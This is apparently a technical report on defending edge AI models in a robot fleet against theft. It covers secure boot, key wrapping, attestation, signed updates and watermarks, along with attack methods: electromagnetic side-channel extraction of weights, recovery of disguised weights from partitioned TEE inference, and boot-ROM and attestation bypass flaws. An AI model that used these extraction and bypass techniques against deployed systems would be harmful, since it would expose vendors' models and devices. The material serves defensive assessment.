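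Timing side channels usually require the attacker to run software on the same chip as the model. DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy, two attacks that Nayan and colleagues describe, measure how quickly the processor can fetch data from its cache, a small fast memory that programs share. From this the attacker can tell which functions the model has just used and work out its structure. Huang and colleagues describe a method that needs no code on the target. Researchers recorded the power use of known models, trained a classifier on the recordings, and used it to predict the structure of an unknown model.

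In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues targeted Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running AI models on edge devices. They measured its electromagnetic emissions, the weak radio signals that any working circuit gives off. From these they recovered the settings of every layer of the model, including each layer's type, number of nodes, size and number of filters, and activation function. Their abstract describes this as the first successful model extraction attack on the chip. They used professional side-channel equipment, as described in *Case Study* (2025) by Keysight, the equipment's manufacturer. According to NC State, their university, the researchers told Google about the weakness.

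Layer settings describe a model's architecture but don't include its weights. A thief who has only these settings still needs data and computing time to train a working model. An attacker also needs the settings before trying to measure the weights.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, took that next step on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Earlier physical attacks on GPUs had recovered only structure, partly because a GPU does many calculations at once and each one adds noise to the signal. The new attack relies on the way a chip adds up numbers. A layer multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds the results. The chip can't do this in one step, so it builds up a running total:

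*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total *s*ⱼ₋₁ can calculate the next total for every possible value of *w*ⱼ. The attacker then predicts the signal from each candidate total, for example by counting the bits that change when it replaces the previous one. Over many recordings with different inputs, the predictions for the correct weight match the measured signal best. The attacker then repeats the process for the next weight.

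For each 16-bit weight, the team tested 35,330 possible values between −5 and 5. Working one weight at a time keeps the search manageable, because guessing all the weights of a nine-weight filter together would mean testing about 10⁴¹ combinations.

The attacker needs an electromagnetic probe, a fast oscilloscope and the target device with its case open and heatsink removed. A second, identical device helps the attacker find the moment in the recording when each weight leaks. The team counted a weight as recovered when its correct value ranked first among all candidates.

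| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Time to record the signals | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

Both results come from versions of EfficientNet-B0, an image model with millions of parameters. The 16-bit test used random weights in place of trained ones. On the Orin Nano, the team stopped after the first layer because the chip combines four weights in each step of the later layers, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The team avoided this on a separate one-layer network by choosing inputs that were mostly zero, but it is not yet known whether an attacker could produce such inputs for the deeper layers of a full model. Horvath and colleagues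 say that extracting a full model was beyond their computing resources, though not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

Once the recordings are ready, one computer needs about six minutes to work out each 16-bit weight. At that rate, recovering the fleet's 3 billion weights would take one computer about 34,000 years, or 1,000 computers about 34 years. If the vendor keeps only 30 million weights private, 1,000 computers could recover those in about four months. Separating the private weights makes them easier to protect, but leaves a thief fewer weights to measure. These estimates are rough because they apply a rate from the first layers of a small image network to a much larger model.

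Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended following guidelines that prevent physical access. This is reasonable for a camera in a locked cabinet but of little use for a robot on a public pavement.

The same signals can also expose a model's inputs. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, used electromagnetic emissions from Google's Edge TPU to recover them. Inputs may include faces or medical images, but an owner worried only about the weights could overlook this risk.

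### How easily local models are stolen

The evidence supports the claim that anyone can copy a whole model from a device if it is stored in an unprotected file. A thief can also copy a model from memory if they control the operating system and the vendor uses a common format. The size of the model hardly matters in either case, since copying 6 GB takes minutes.

By contrast, the work of extracting a model through physical side channels grows with its number of weights. The attacks on Nvidia's chips succeeded on the first layers of one image model and on a single-layer test network, and the Edge TPU attack recovered layer settings. None of these results shows that someone can extract a 3-billion-weight model from a robot's radio emissions. A headline such as "researchers steal AI model from chip" can refer to any of these results.

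A thief who wants to run the model for free needs all of it, but one who wants to fool the robots may need only an imperfect copy. The earlier experiments with power measurements found that imperfect copies could produce adversarial examples as well as exact ones did.

Anyone who holds a robot can also show it pictures, record its answers and train a substitute on them, without extracting any weights. Nayan and colleagues repeated an attack of this kind, ML-Doctor, and got accuracies of 92% to 94% in the original test setting. The attack assumes that the thief knows something about the training data, and the tool couldn't load any of the eight real-world models the team tried. Nayan and colleagues suggest that a defender could detect thousands of queries from the extra power they use, but nobody would notice this on a stolen robot with its network connection switched off.

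The owner has reason to secure the stored model before shielding the chip, because shielding won't protect a model that a thief can read from the memory card.

### What an assessor checks on a sample device

An assessor should choose two robots from normal production stock, because development units often have open ports that the factory closes on production units. The vendor should also supply a copy of the private weights. The assessor can then search storage and memory for stretches of those weights, which is much faster than identifying an unknown model.

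The checks below test the goal that someone who keeps one robot for a month cannot read the private weights.

| Route | What the assessor does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Reads the storage of a switched-off robot and a downloaded update | Any readable private weights |
| Keys | Tries to decrypt the copied storage on an ordinary computer, then in the second robot | Decryption works in either place |
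| Memory | Searches the memory during inference, with full control of the operating system | Any readable private weights |
| Compiled code | Runs current reverse-engineering tools on the program | Recovery of private weights |
| Debug ports | Tests every port and service contact on the board | Access to memory without a credential specific to that robot |
| Induced faults | Has a laboratory disturb the processor during start-up | A fault that unlocks a port, releases a key or skips a signature check |
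| Physical signals | Has a laboratory measure emissions while the model runs | Recovery of private weights within the month |

The robot has to last ten years, and someone may well find a way to take over its operating system in that time. The memory check therefore gives the assessor a level of control that customers don't have, though vendors may object to this. The robot fails if taking over the operating system exposes the model. A vendor that cannot pass should change the written goal to exclude attackers who control the operating system, and plan for the model to leak.

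An encrypted-looking file isn't a pass either, since high entropy can mean compression. The assessor has to establish where the key is.

Side-channel results need more careful reading. A laboratory usually starts with a leakage test, which compares recordings made with one weight fixed against recordings in which that weight varies. At each moment in the recordings it calculates

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

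where *m* is the average signal in each set, *v* its variance and *n* the number of recordings. By convention, a value of *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 marks a possible leak. Horvath and colleagues found leaks from the first weight of a filter with 30,000 recordings, but needed up to 20 million to recover weights. A leak alone is therefore a reason for further testing, not a failure. It becomes a failure when the laboratory can turn it into private weights within the time and budget that the goal allows the attacker.

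Sometimes a tool won't run on the robot, as Nayan and colleagues found repeatedly. When this happens, the assessor should record the check as "not tested", because a thief with more time may get the tool to work.

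## Protecting the stored model: secure boot, encryption and signed updates

A vendor can stop the easiest thefts by encrypting the model and making the decryption key usable only on a robot that runs the vendor's software. This takes six steps, and their order matters because each relies on the one before it.

| Step | What it stops | How it fails without the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish a root of trust | Someone replacing the key that all later checks use | Nothing comes before it, so a flaw here undermines every other step |
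| 2. Verify each boot stage | Modified system software | The attacker swaps the vendor's public key for their own and signs whatever they like |
| 3. Close debug access | Reading the memory through a cable | The attacker starts software that opens the port again |
| 4. Encrypt the model | Copying the model from the memory card | The attacker reads the key, or the decrypted model, through the debug port |
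| 5. Bind the key to the device and its software | Decrypting a copied card on another machine | There is nothing to unlock, because the model is already readable |
| 6. Release the key only after attestation | Loading the model on a stolen, altered or outdated robot | The robot gets the key once, and a thief can copy it to any computer |

### From the first code to the model file

Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only software carrying a valid signature. It relies on code that the chip maker fixes in read-only memory (ROM) and on fuses, which are bits that a manufacturer can set only once. On Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules, small computers for robots and cameras, the device's vendor burns a hash of its own public key into the fuses. At power-on, the ROM code reads the first bootloader and the public key from flash memory, compares the key's hash with the one in the fuses, and then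 uses the key to check the bootloader's signature. Each program checks the next until the chain reaches UEFI, the program that loads the operating system. UEFI uses its own keys to check the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The secure boot fuses on a new Jetson module are blank. A robot works perfectly well that way, so nobody would notice in normal use if a vendor forgot to set them and shipped 2,000 robots that will run anyone's software. An assessor can check by trying to start a robot with a wrongly signed image.

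The secure boot chain often ends at the kernel, so it doesn't verify the obstacle model, its thresholds or the code that prepares its input. The vendor has to extend the chain to these files, for example with a signed list of hashes that the robot checks before loading them.

No update can correct a flaw in the ROM of chips already sold. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) describes such a flaw in four of the company's small ESP32 processors. ECDSA is a common signature method based on elliptic curves, in which each signature consists of two numbers. The ROM code does not properly check that both numbers are in the permitted range, so it may accept an invalid signature. Someone who can rewrite the flash memory could then run their own firmware even with secure boot switched on. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026)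 reports a similarly unfixable USB flaw in the boot ROM of two generations of Apple's chips.

A vendor can repair later boot stages, but only slowly. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies' AI models independently found a flaw that attackers can use to bypass secure boot. The faulty code is in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Jetson's UEFI program also builds on EDK II, so a robot vendor should check whether its version contains the affected code.

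### Debug access for repairs

A Jetson vendor can burn another fuse to close the processor's debug port permanently. This is the safest choice, but it makes faulty robots harder to diagnose. Some chips instead keep the port locked until they receive an unlock token signed by the vendor.

Such a token has to name a single device. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, records that this binding was missing in Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design for data-centre chips. Someone with access to the service that signs the tokens could use a valid one on a device it was not meant for. The flaw scores only 1.8 out of 10 for severity, partly because the attacker needs that access. In a robot fleet, though, a repair shop could use an unbound token for one robot to open all 2,000. The robot should also erase its model key before it unlocks the port, since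 a repair shop rarely needs the weights.

### One encrypted file and 2,000 wrapped keys

The vendor could encrypt the model separately for each robot, but would then have to produce and store 2,000 files of 6 GB, or 12 TB for every release. Key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another, avoids this. The vendor encrypts the model *M* once with a random model key *K*, then wraps *K* separately for each robot *i* with that robot's device key *D*ᵢ:

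*C* = Encrypt(*K*, *M*)

*W*ᵢ = Wrap(*D*ᵢ, *K*)

Every robot receives the same file *C* and its own wrapped key *W*ᵢ. A common wrapping method turns a 32-byte key into 40 bytes, so the 2,000 wrapped keys take 80 kB in total. Each robot still downloads 6 GB, so the network carries 12 TB either way. The scheme reduces encryption work and storage, and any download server can hold the shared file because it cannot be decrypted without a key.

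The vendor should use authenticated encryption, which adds check values so that the robot can detect changes to the file. If the robot decrypts the file in 4 MB pieces, it has 1,500 pieces to check, and a 16-byte check value for each piece adds 24 kB in total. The pieces also need to be numbered, or an attacker could rearrange them unnoticed.

All of this depends on where *D*ᵢ comes from. On Jetson Orin, the vendor can burn a secret key of its choice into the fuses, and software in the trusted execution environment uses it to decrypt a small file of other keys. If the vendor burns the same secret into every robot to simplify production, the device keys may also be identical, in which case a wrapped key copied from one robot would work in all the others. The assessor's test, which tries to decrypt a copied card in a second robot, would detect this.

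A device secret alone doesn't show which software is asking for the key. DICE, a layered design that CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifications adopt for the ROM, ties the two together. At each stage of the start-up, the running code calculates a new secret from its own secret and a hash of the next program:

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₙ, hash(program *n* + 1))

*F* is a one-way function, so the next program can't recover the earlier secret. If an attacker changes one bit of the program, the hash and the new secret both change, so the device can't unwrap the model key. Genuine updates also change the hash, so the vendor has to supply a newly wrapped key with each one. Otherwise the robot will restart without being able to read its obstacle model.

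### Releasing the key after attestation

Attestation is signed evidence from a device of its hardware and software. The vendor's server first sends the robot a new random number. The robot's root of trust signs this number together with the hashes of the software it measured during start-up. Because the number is different each time, an attacker cannot replay an earlier valid response. The server checks the signature, compares the hashes with its list of approved versions, and sends the wrapped model key only if everything matches.

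This lets the vendor refuse the key to a robot that the operator has reported stolen, or to one that still runs software with a known flaw. However, the robot needs a connection to get the key. If it requests the key at every start, a robot that restarts in a basement car park with no signal can't load its obstacle model and has to stay where it is. The vendor could let robots keep the wrapped key for a day, but a thief could then start a stolen robot for up to a day after the vendor begins refusing the key. Jetson's software includes a firmware TPM, a security module implemented as a program, which can record the start-up hashes and sign them.

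Attestation can also produce a valid signature for a false report, as recent flaws in Caliptra show. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) studies bugs in which software breaks its own implicit rules. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), one of them was in Caliptra's firmware update process and could allow the root of trust to run unverified firmware. An AI model found the flaw by working through the source code, and the maintainers patched it before publication.

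OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), published in August, explains how such a bypass can work. During an update, Caliptra checks new firmware in a temporary area of memory and then loads it. The ROM did not verify that the address it received for this area matched the one the hardware prescribes. An attacker who already controlled the firmware of a neighbouring controller could supply a different address and swap the firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded. Attestation still reported the hash of the original firmware, so a server releasing keys would not have detected the swap. The attacker must already control the neighbouring controller's firmware, which helps explain the moderate severity score of 5.7.

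It is not confirmed that this is the flaw Anthropic reported. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists a second bypass in Caliptra's update process from the same year, which Nvidia's researchers found. The August entry also lists version 2.1.1 as both affected and fixed. A buyer should ask the chip maker which ROM is in the chip, since a patch to the published design doesn't change chips already made. NCC Group's 2023 assessment of Caliptra for Microsoft doesn't resolve this either, because the August entry concerns versions from 2.1.0 onwards, which came later.

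A program can easily make the same mistake with a model file. If it checks the file's hash on the memory card and then reads the card again to load the weights, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads. The program should first copy the weights into protected memory and then check that copy. Writing such rules down also helps reviewers. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of 21 known bugs from the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke.

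### One successful extraction is enough

Each robot has its own device key, but all 2,000 run the same model. Someone who copies the model from one robot's memory doesn't need to unwrap the other 1,999 keys.

Suppose the chance that a capable thief gets hold of a particular robot and extracts the model is *p* per year. Over ten years, the fleet has 20,000 robot-years of exposure, and the chance of at least one extraction is

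1 − (1 − *p*)^20,000

With a *p* of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 86%, and with 1 in 100,000 it is 18%. These values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody publishes such rates, but a protection that looks excellent on one robot can still fail somewhere in a fleet.

After discovering a theft, the vendor can encrypt the next model with a new key and withhold that key from the compromised robot. The thief still has the old model, which will behave much like the new one if the vendor has only retrained it slightly.

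### Signed updates and protection against old versions

An update replaces the software and the model on all 2,000 robots, so the robot has to check it at least as strictly as it checks its own start-up. The vendor signs a manifest, a short file that lists the name, version, size and hash of every file in the release, with an expiry date. The robot then works through the update in this order:

1. It checks the manifest's signature, version and expiry date.
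2. It writes the new files to a spare storage area and checks their hashes.
3. It restarts from the spare area and tests the new model on stored street pictures with known answers.
4. If the test succeeds, it records the new version as the lowest it will accept.

The last step is needed because signatures on old versions stay valid, so an attacker could otherwise install an old release and exploit a flaw the vendor has since fixed. The obstacle model needs its own minimum version for the same reason, to prevent an attacker from reinstalling an old model with a known blind spot. The robot raises the minimum only after the test, so it can still return to the old release if the new one fails.

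The minimum version has to be stored where an attacker can't reset it. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* describes how researchers at Technische Universität Berlin defeated a similar counter, which limits the number of PIN guesses on a PC. On some AMD machines, they copied the flash chip's contents while the count was low and restored that copy after using up their guesses. Certain Winbond flash chips have built-in protection against this, but a brief voltage disturbance made them leak the key that authenticates the counter's commands, and the only fix is to replace the chip. The attacks cut the time to find a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days.

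Fuses are a safer place for the counter because nobody can unset them, but each chip has a limited number. If a chip reserves 32 fuses for the counter and each increase uses one, a vendor that raises the minimum with every monthly release would use them all in under three years. The vendor should raise the minimum only for releases that fix a security flaw, and 32 fuses allow about three such increases a year for ten years.

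An attacker who can't install an old version may block the new one instead. The manifest's expiry date lets the robot detect that it has received no valid manifest for, say, two weeks, and alert the operator. The robot shouldn't stop working automatically at that point, because anyone with a radio jammer could then disable the fleet.

### Separate signing roles

If one key signs every update, anyone who steals it can sign malicious software that every robot will accept. Uptane, an open design for updating vehicles, divides the authority to approve updates between two collections of signed files. The image repository lists every genuine release, and the vendor keeps that repository's most important signing keys offline. The director repository specifies what each vehicle should install. Its keys are on a connected server because the instructions differ between vehicles. A vehicle's main computer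 installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash.

An attacker who takes over the director server can choose among the vendor's genuine releases but can't introduce new software. Someone with only the image repository's keys can sign malware, but vehicles won't install it without an instruction from the director. Control units with little memory may check only the director's signature, so an attacker needs only the director's keys to attack them.

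Each repository has four signing roles. The root role specifies the keys for all the others and can replace them if they are stolen. The targets role signs the file hashes, the snapshot role signs a list of which versions belong together, and the timestamp role regularly signs a short statement identifying the newest snapshot. A vendor can require several signatures for one role, such as signatures from three of five people for the root role.

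For the delivery fleet, the perception team could sign the obstacle model, the firmware team could sign the system software, and the operations server could sign the robots' daily instructions. An attacker who hijacked an operations account could still do harm by delaying updates or assigning the wrong signed release, but could not install a new program on the 2,000 robots.

### Signatures that have to last ten years

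With a large enough quantum computer, an attacker could work out the vendor's private RSA or ECDSA key from the public key that every robot carries, and sign malicious firmware that the robots would accept.

An update can't replace a signature check in ROM, which is why the NSA gives priority to firmware signatures in the move to post-quantum cryptography. If the chip supports only RSA or ECDSA, the vendor can still make the update program require a second, post-quantum signature. This stops a remote attacker from installing a forged update, but not someone who opens the case and rewrites the flash memory, because only the ROM's RSA or ECDSA check protects the first bootloader.

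Two post-quantum signature methods, LMS and XMSS, rely only on hash functions. In a common version of LMS, the vendor starts with 34 random secret values, hashes each one 255 times in a row to form a chain, and combines the ends of the 34 chains into a one-time public key. The message hash has 32 bytes, each a number between 0 and 255 with its own chain. For a number *b*, the signature contains the value after *b* steps along the chain, and the device hashes it another 255 − *b* times to check that it reaches the expected end. The other two chains encode a checksum, which prevents an attacker from moving further along a chain to sign a larger number.

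Each set of chains can sign only one message, so the vendor prepares many sets and joins their public keys in a tree of hashes, with a single hash at the top. A tree with 10 levels holds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 one-time keys. The signature is 1,452 bytes long and contains 34 chain values (1,088 bytes), 10 hashes that lead up the tree (320 bytes) and 44 bytes of other data.

ML-DSA is a general-purpose signature standard whose security depends on the difficulty of solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It has no comparable limit on the number of signatures.

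| Method | Public key | Signature | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer could forge signatures |
| LMS, 10 levels | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 1,024 signatures per key |
| XMSS, 10 levels | 68 bytes | 2,500 bytes | 1,024 signatures per key |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Larger keys and signatures, and younger mathematics |

Even the largest of these signatures is negligible in size compared with a 6 GB model. The public key doesn't need much fuse space either, because the fuses hold only its hash. The harder constraint is that the ROM must already contain the code to check the signature, and the device must have enough working memory to run it.

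With monthly releases and four signed boot programs in each, the fleet needs 480 signatures in ten years, well within the limit of 1,024. If the operations server also signs a separate instruction for every robot and release, it needs another 240,000. A 20-level tree would allow about a million, but ML-DSA is a better fit for a busy online server. If someone restores an LMS or XMSS server from a backup, it may use the same one-time key twice, and an attacker could combine the two signatures to forge a third. The US standard for LMS and XMSS therefore requires signing hardware that never exports the private key.

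A signature check fixed in ROM can't be changed later, so hash-based signatures are the cautious choice for it. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports on four papers from Anthropic about lattice cryptography. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for problems related to ML-DSA. At practical sizes, the algorithm is far slower than known attacks, so it doesn't break ML-DSA. Experts still recommend moving to post-quantum methods and keeping the ability to change methods later.

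OpenAI and Anthropic say that their separate discoveries about current cryptography do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to migrate their own systems by mid-2027. Suitable hardware is already available for data centres. ABI Research's *Caliptra 2.1 RTL Released by CHIPS Alliance* notes that the October 2025 version of the design includes a circuit for ML-DSA-87. A robot vendor should ask which signature methods a chip's ROM can verify before ordering 2,000 chips.

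### Watermarks as evidence after a theft

The model will probably leak at some point, so the vendor may want to prove that a copy is its own. A watermark is a hidden property that only the model's owner knows how to test. In the most practical form, the owner makes the model give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret mark, such as a small square in one corner. The owner can then test a suspected copy by sending it marked images, without seeing its weights.

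Owners usually add a watermark during training, but models on phones come in a format that doesn't allow training. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a watermark to the model in a finished Android app. It extracts the model, rebuilds it as a file with editable weights, calculates the watermark and puts the app back together. The team designed it for app stores because many developers don't know how to protect a model.

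The tool avoids training by changing a single layer near the end of the network. If *X* contains the layer's inputs for the marked images, *W* its weights and *b* a set of constants, the outputs are *Y* = *XW* + *b*. Each output is a score for one label, and the highest score decides the answer. The tool swaps scores so that the secret label gets the highest one, which gives a new table *Y′*. It then solves for weights that produce *Y′*:

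*W′* = *X*⁺(*Y′* − *b*)

*X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the closest solution even when no exact one exists. The calculation takes a single pass through the model. If the original training data is missing, THEMIS makes substitutes from a public collection of AI-generated images and labels them with the model's outputs.

On three standard image models and four datasets, the method achieved a watermark success rate of over 80% in every case, with a smaller loss of accuracy than the alternatives. In a separate test on 403 real apps, the tool watermarked 327 (81.14%), including apps that recognise skin cancer and safety gear. This second figure measures how often the tool could process an app, and is little evidence of whether the watermark would survive a determined thief. The team argues that a thief who doesn't know the watermark can at most add a new one, and that the original would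 still be verifiable. Vendors should test that claim against further training and other changes to the stolen copy before relying on it in court.

A court would also want to know how likely a false match is. Suppose an unrelated model gives the secret label for 5% of marked images. If the tests are independent, the chance of 8 or more matches out of 10 is about 1 in 600 million. In practice the tests aren't fully independent, because the same mark may confuse other models in the same way. The owner should therefore also run the test on several unrelated models.

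A watermark of this kind is a deliberate error, and anyone who discovers the mark could print it on a poster to trigger it, which is a problem for robots but mostly not for phone apps. The vendor should choose a mark that a camera can't capture in the street, such as an exact pattern of pixel values. The wrong answer should also never make the robot less cautious, so it could be "bollard" in place of "bin" but not "empty pavement" in place of "person".

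A shared watermark proves where the model came from but not which robot leaked it. Tracing the leak requires a slightly different model on every robot, which again means 12 TB of separate files. If only the 60 MB of private weights differ, the total falls to 120 GB. A thief with two robots could still compare their copies, find the differences and try to remove them.

### For and against obfuscation

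Obfuscation makes the model or its program harder to understand. The vendor can rename layers, use an unusual file format or spread the weights across misleading calculations. Obfuscation needs no special hardware and defeats tools that look for common formats. If the vendor changes the obfuscation with every release, a thief may have to repeat some of the work.

However, the results for DynaMO showed that a disguise can leave about half the weights recoverable. That tool's extra memory use would come to about 1.7 GB for the fleet's 6 GB model if the same proportion applied. The disguise also makes it harder for the vendor's own engineers to investigate a braking error. It is supposed to force a thief to use skilled labour, but that labour is getting cheaper as AI systems take over more of the work of analysing programs.

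Light obfuscation is reasonable for a vendor that has completed the six steps and can spare the memory. An assessor should not count it towards the goal of keeping the private weights unreadable for a month unless a laboratory has tried for a month to undo it and failed.

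## Running the model inside protected hardware

Encryption protects the stored model only until the robot loads it. The robot has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and it keeps them readable in memory for as long as it operates. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should protect the decrypted weights, but large models rarely fit inside one, and models that do fit run slowly.

### Too little memory and no graphics processor

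The vendor can shrink the obstacle model from 6 GB to 1.5 GB by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. A TEE on an edge device typically has at most 128 MB of secure memory, so the model is still about 12 times too large. Microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers in sensors and motor controllers, have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026).

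A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run a model too large for its memory by loading one piece, using it and replacing it with the next. It must reload the weights for each image, so if a robot checks 10 images a second with a 1.5 GB model, the TEE has to fetch and decrypt 15 GB of weights every second.

The memory limit is partly the vendor's choice. On Arm chips the TEE is usually TrustZone, which divides the system into a Secure World and a Normal World, and a vendor can often assign more of the main memory to the Secure World. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the tradeoff for language models on phones, where a model that stays in secure memory answers quickly but makes that memory unavailable to everything else. A phone can unload its assistant between questions, but a robot's obstacle model runs constantly, so the robot would have to give up the 1.5 GB permanently.

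Speed is the other obstacle, because most edge TEEs run on the general-purpose processor and can't use the GPU. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared GPU and TEE speeds on a desktop PC with SGX, Intel's TEE. ResNet18, a small image classifier, handled 289 images a second on the GPU and fewer than 8 inside the TEE. At 8 images a second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers about 20 cm between images. The fleet's obstacle model has about 250 times as many weights as ResNet18, so it would probably run even more slowly.

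Some hardware, such as Nvidia's recent server GPUs, includes the accelerator in the protected area, but few edge devices have such a chip. *ASGARD* describes a way to do this on existing Arm chips, using virtualization to give the TEE control of the chip's built-in accelerator, and reports almost no loss of speed. Most research instead treats the GPU as untrusted. In partitioned inference, the TEE keeps some layers or secrets, and an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic, which the attacker can observe.

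### Hiding the input from the GPU

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying a matrix of inputs, *X*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. Non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, come between these multiplications. They take only about 1.5% of the computation, according to an earlier measurement that Zhang and colleagues cite, so the trusted execution environment (TEE) can do them and send the multiplications to hardware outside it.

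To hide *X*, the TEE adds a matrix of secret random numbers, *R*, and sends *X* + *R* to the GPU. The GPU returns (*X* + *R*)*W*, which equals *XW* + *RW*, and the TEE subtracts *RW*. In this example a semicolon starts a new row:

*X* = [1 2; 3 4], *W* = [2 1; 0 3], *R* = [5 7; 6 2]

The GPU receives *X* + *R* = [6 9; 9 6] and returns [12 33; 18 27]. The TEE subtracts *RW* = [10 26; 12 12] to get *XW* = [2 7; 6 15].

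The mask hides the input completely only if every masked value is equally likely. Zhang and colleagues achieve this by rounding the inputs to 8-bit numbers and using arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12.

Calculating *RW* for the subtraction takes as much work as calculating *XW*, so the TEE or the vendor has to prepare it in advance. Each mask needs its own *RW*, and a robot that checks 10 images a second for 8 hours uses 288,000 masks a day for every layer. Reusing masks would reduce this work, but if the TEE sends *X*₁ + *R* and later *X*₂ + *R*, an attacker can subtract one from the other and learn *X*₁ − *X*₂. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, identify a weakness of this kind in a common design for language models, where a fixed set of secrets calculated beforehand speeds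 up the masking.

The TEE also has to check the GPU's answer, because an attacker who controls the GPU could return numbers that mean "empty pavement". Zhang and colleagues use Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE chooses a secret random vector *s* and calculates *Ws* in advance. It then multiplies the GPU's answer by *s* and compares the result with (*X* + *R*)(*Ws*). With *s* = (1, 2), *Ws* is (4, 6), and both sides equal (78, 72). The test takes far less arithmetic than the full multiplication, and a false answer almost certainly fails it.

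None of this hides *W*, which is readable in the GPU's memory. Masking the input is useful when the data is secret and the model isn't. A thief who steals a robot can point its camera at anything, so in that case the secret to protect is the model, not the input.

### Hiding the weights from the GPU

To hide the weight matrix *W* from the GPU, the trusted execution environment (TEE) can give the GPU a changed version of *W* to multiply by, then correct the result. The change has to be simple, because correcting the result must take much less work than the multiplication itself. Most schemes therefore multiply each column of *W* by a secret number (scaling) and put the columns in a secret order (permutation).

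The columns of *W* in the example are (2, 0) and (1, 3). The TEE multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the GPU holds [2 6; 6 0]. The GPU multiplies *X* by this matrix and returns [14 6; 30 18]. The TEE swaps the columns back and divides them by 3 and 2, which again gives [2 7; 6 15].

This would be a reasonable disguise if the attacker knew nothing about *W*. But most vendors fine-tune a public base model, and fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Suppose the matching columns in the public model are (2, 0.1) and (0.9, 3.1). Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, so the attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity:

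cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 for two columns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The GPU's first column, (2, 6), scores 0.36 against the first public column and 0.999 against the second, which reveals that the columns were swapped. The GPU's column is 1.96 times as long as the matching public column, close to the secret factor of 2. Dividing the GPU's column by 1.96 gives (1.02, 3.06), very near the private column (1, 3). The attacker has recovered the fine-tuned weights, including most of the changes from fine-tuning.

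Matching is easier with real columns because they have hundreds of entries, and unrelated columns of that length are almost at right angles. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between fine-tuned columns and public ones. The distance averaged 0.0006 for the true match and 0.80 for the next closest column.

The ArrowMatch attack recovered at least 99.98% of the column order in the models checked. It then adjusted the column lengths using a training set less than 1% of the size of the original. Against five published disguises, the copies were on average 1.64 to 1.68 times as accurate as copies trained only on the model's answers, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. On GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the copies labelled the sentiment of film reviews with about 95% accuracy,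 the same as the original.

### Keeping only some layers in the TEE

Other schemes leave most of the weights undisguised and put only the supposedly sensitive part in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues sorted the published designs into five groups and attacked one from each, using three image models and four datasets. The attacker downloads a public model with the same structure, replaces its weights with the victim's weights that are exposed on the GPU, and trains the result on a limited number of the victim model's outputs.

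The team compared each design with running the whole model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where an attacker sees only the model's answers. They also measured how much of the computation each design would have to move into the TEE to be equally secure.

| What the TEE keeps | Design tested | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to a full TEE | Arithmetic needed in the TEE to match a full TEE |
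|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92 times | 82% |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 4.03 times | 95% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | Magnitude | 3.91 times | 91% |
| A random 20% of the layers | SOTER | 3.76 times | 95% |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28 times | Not adjustable |
| Nothing | None | 4.28 times | Not applicable |

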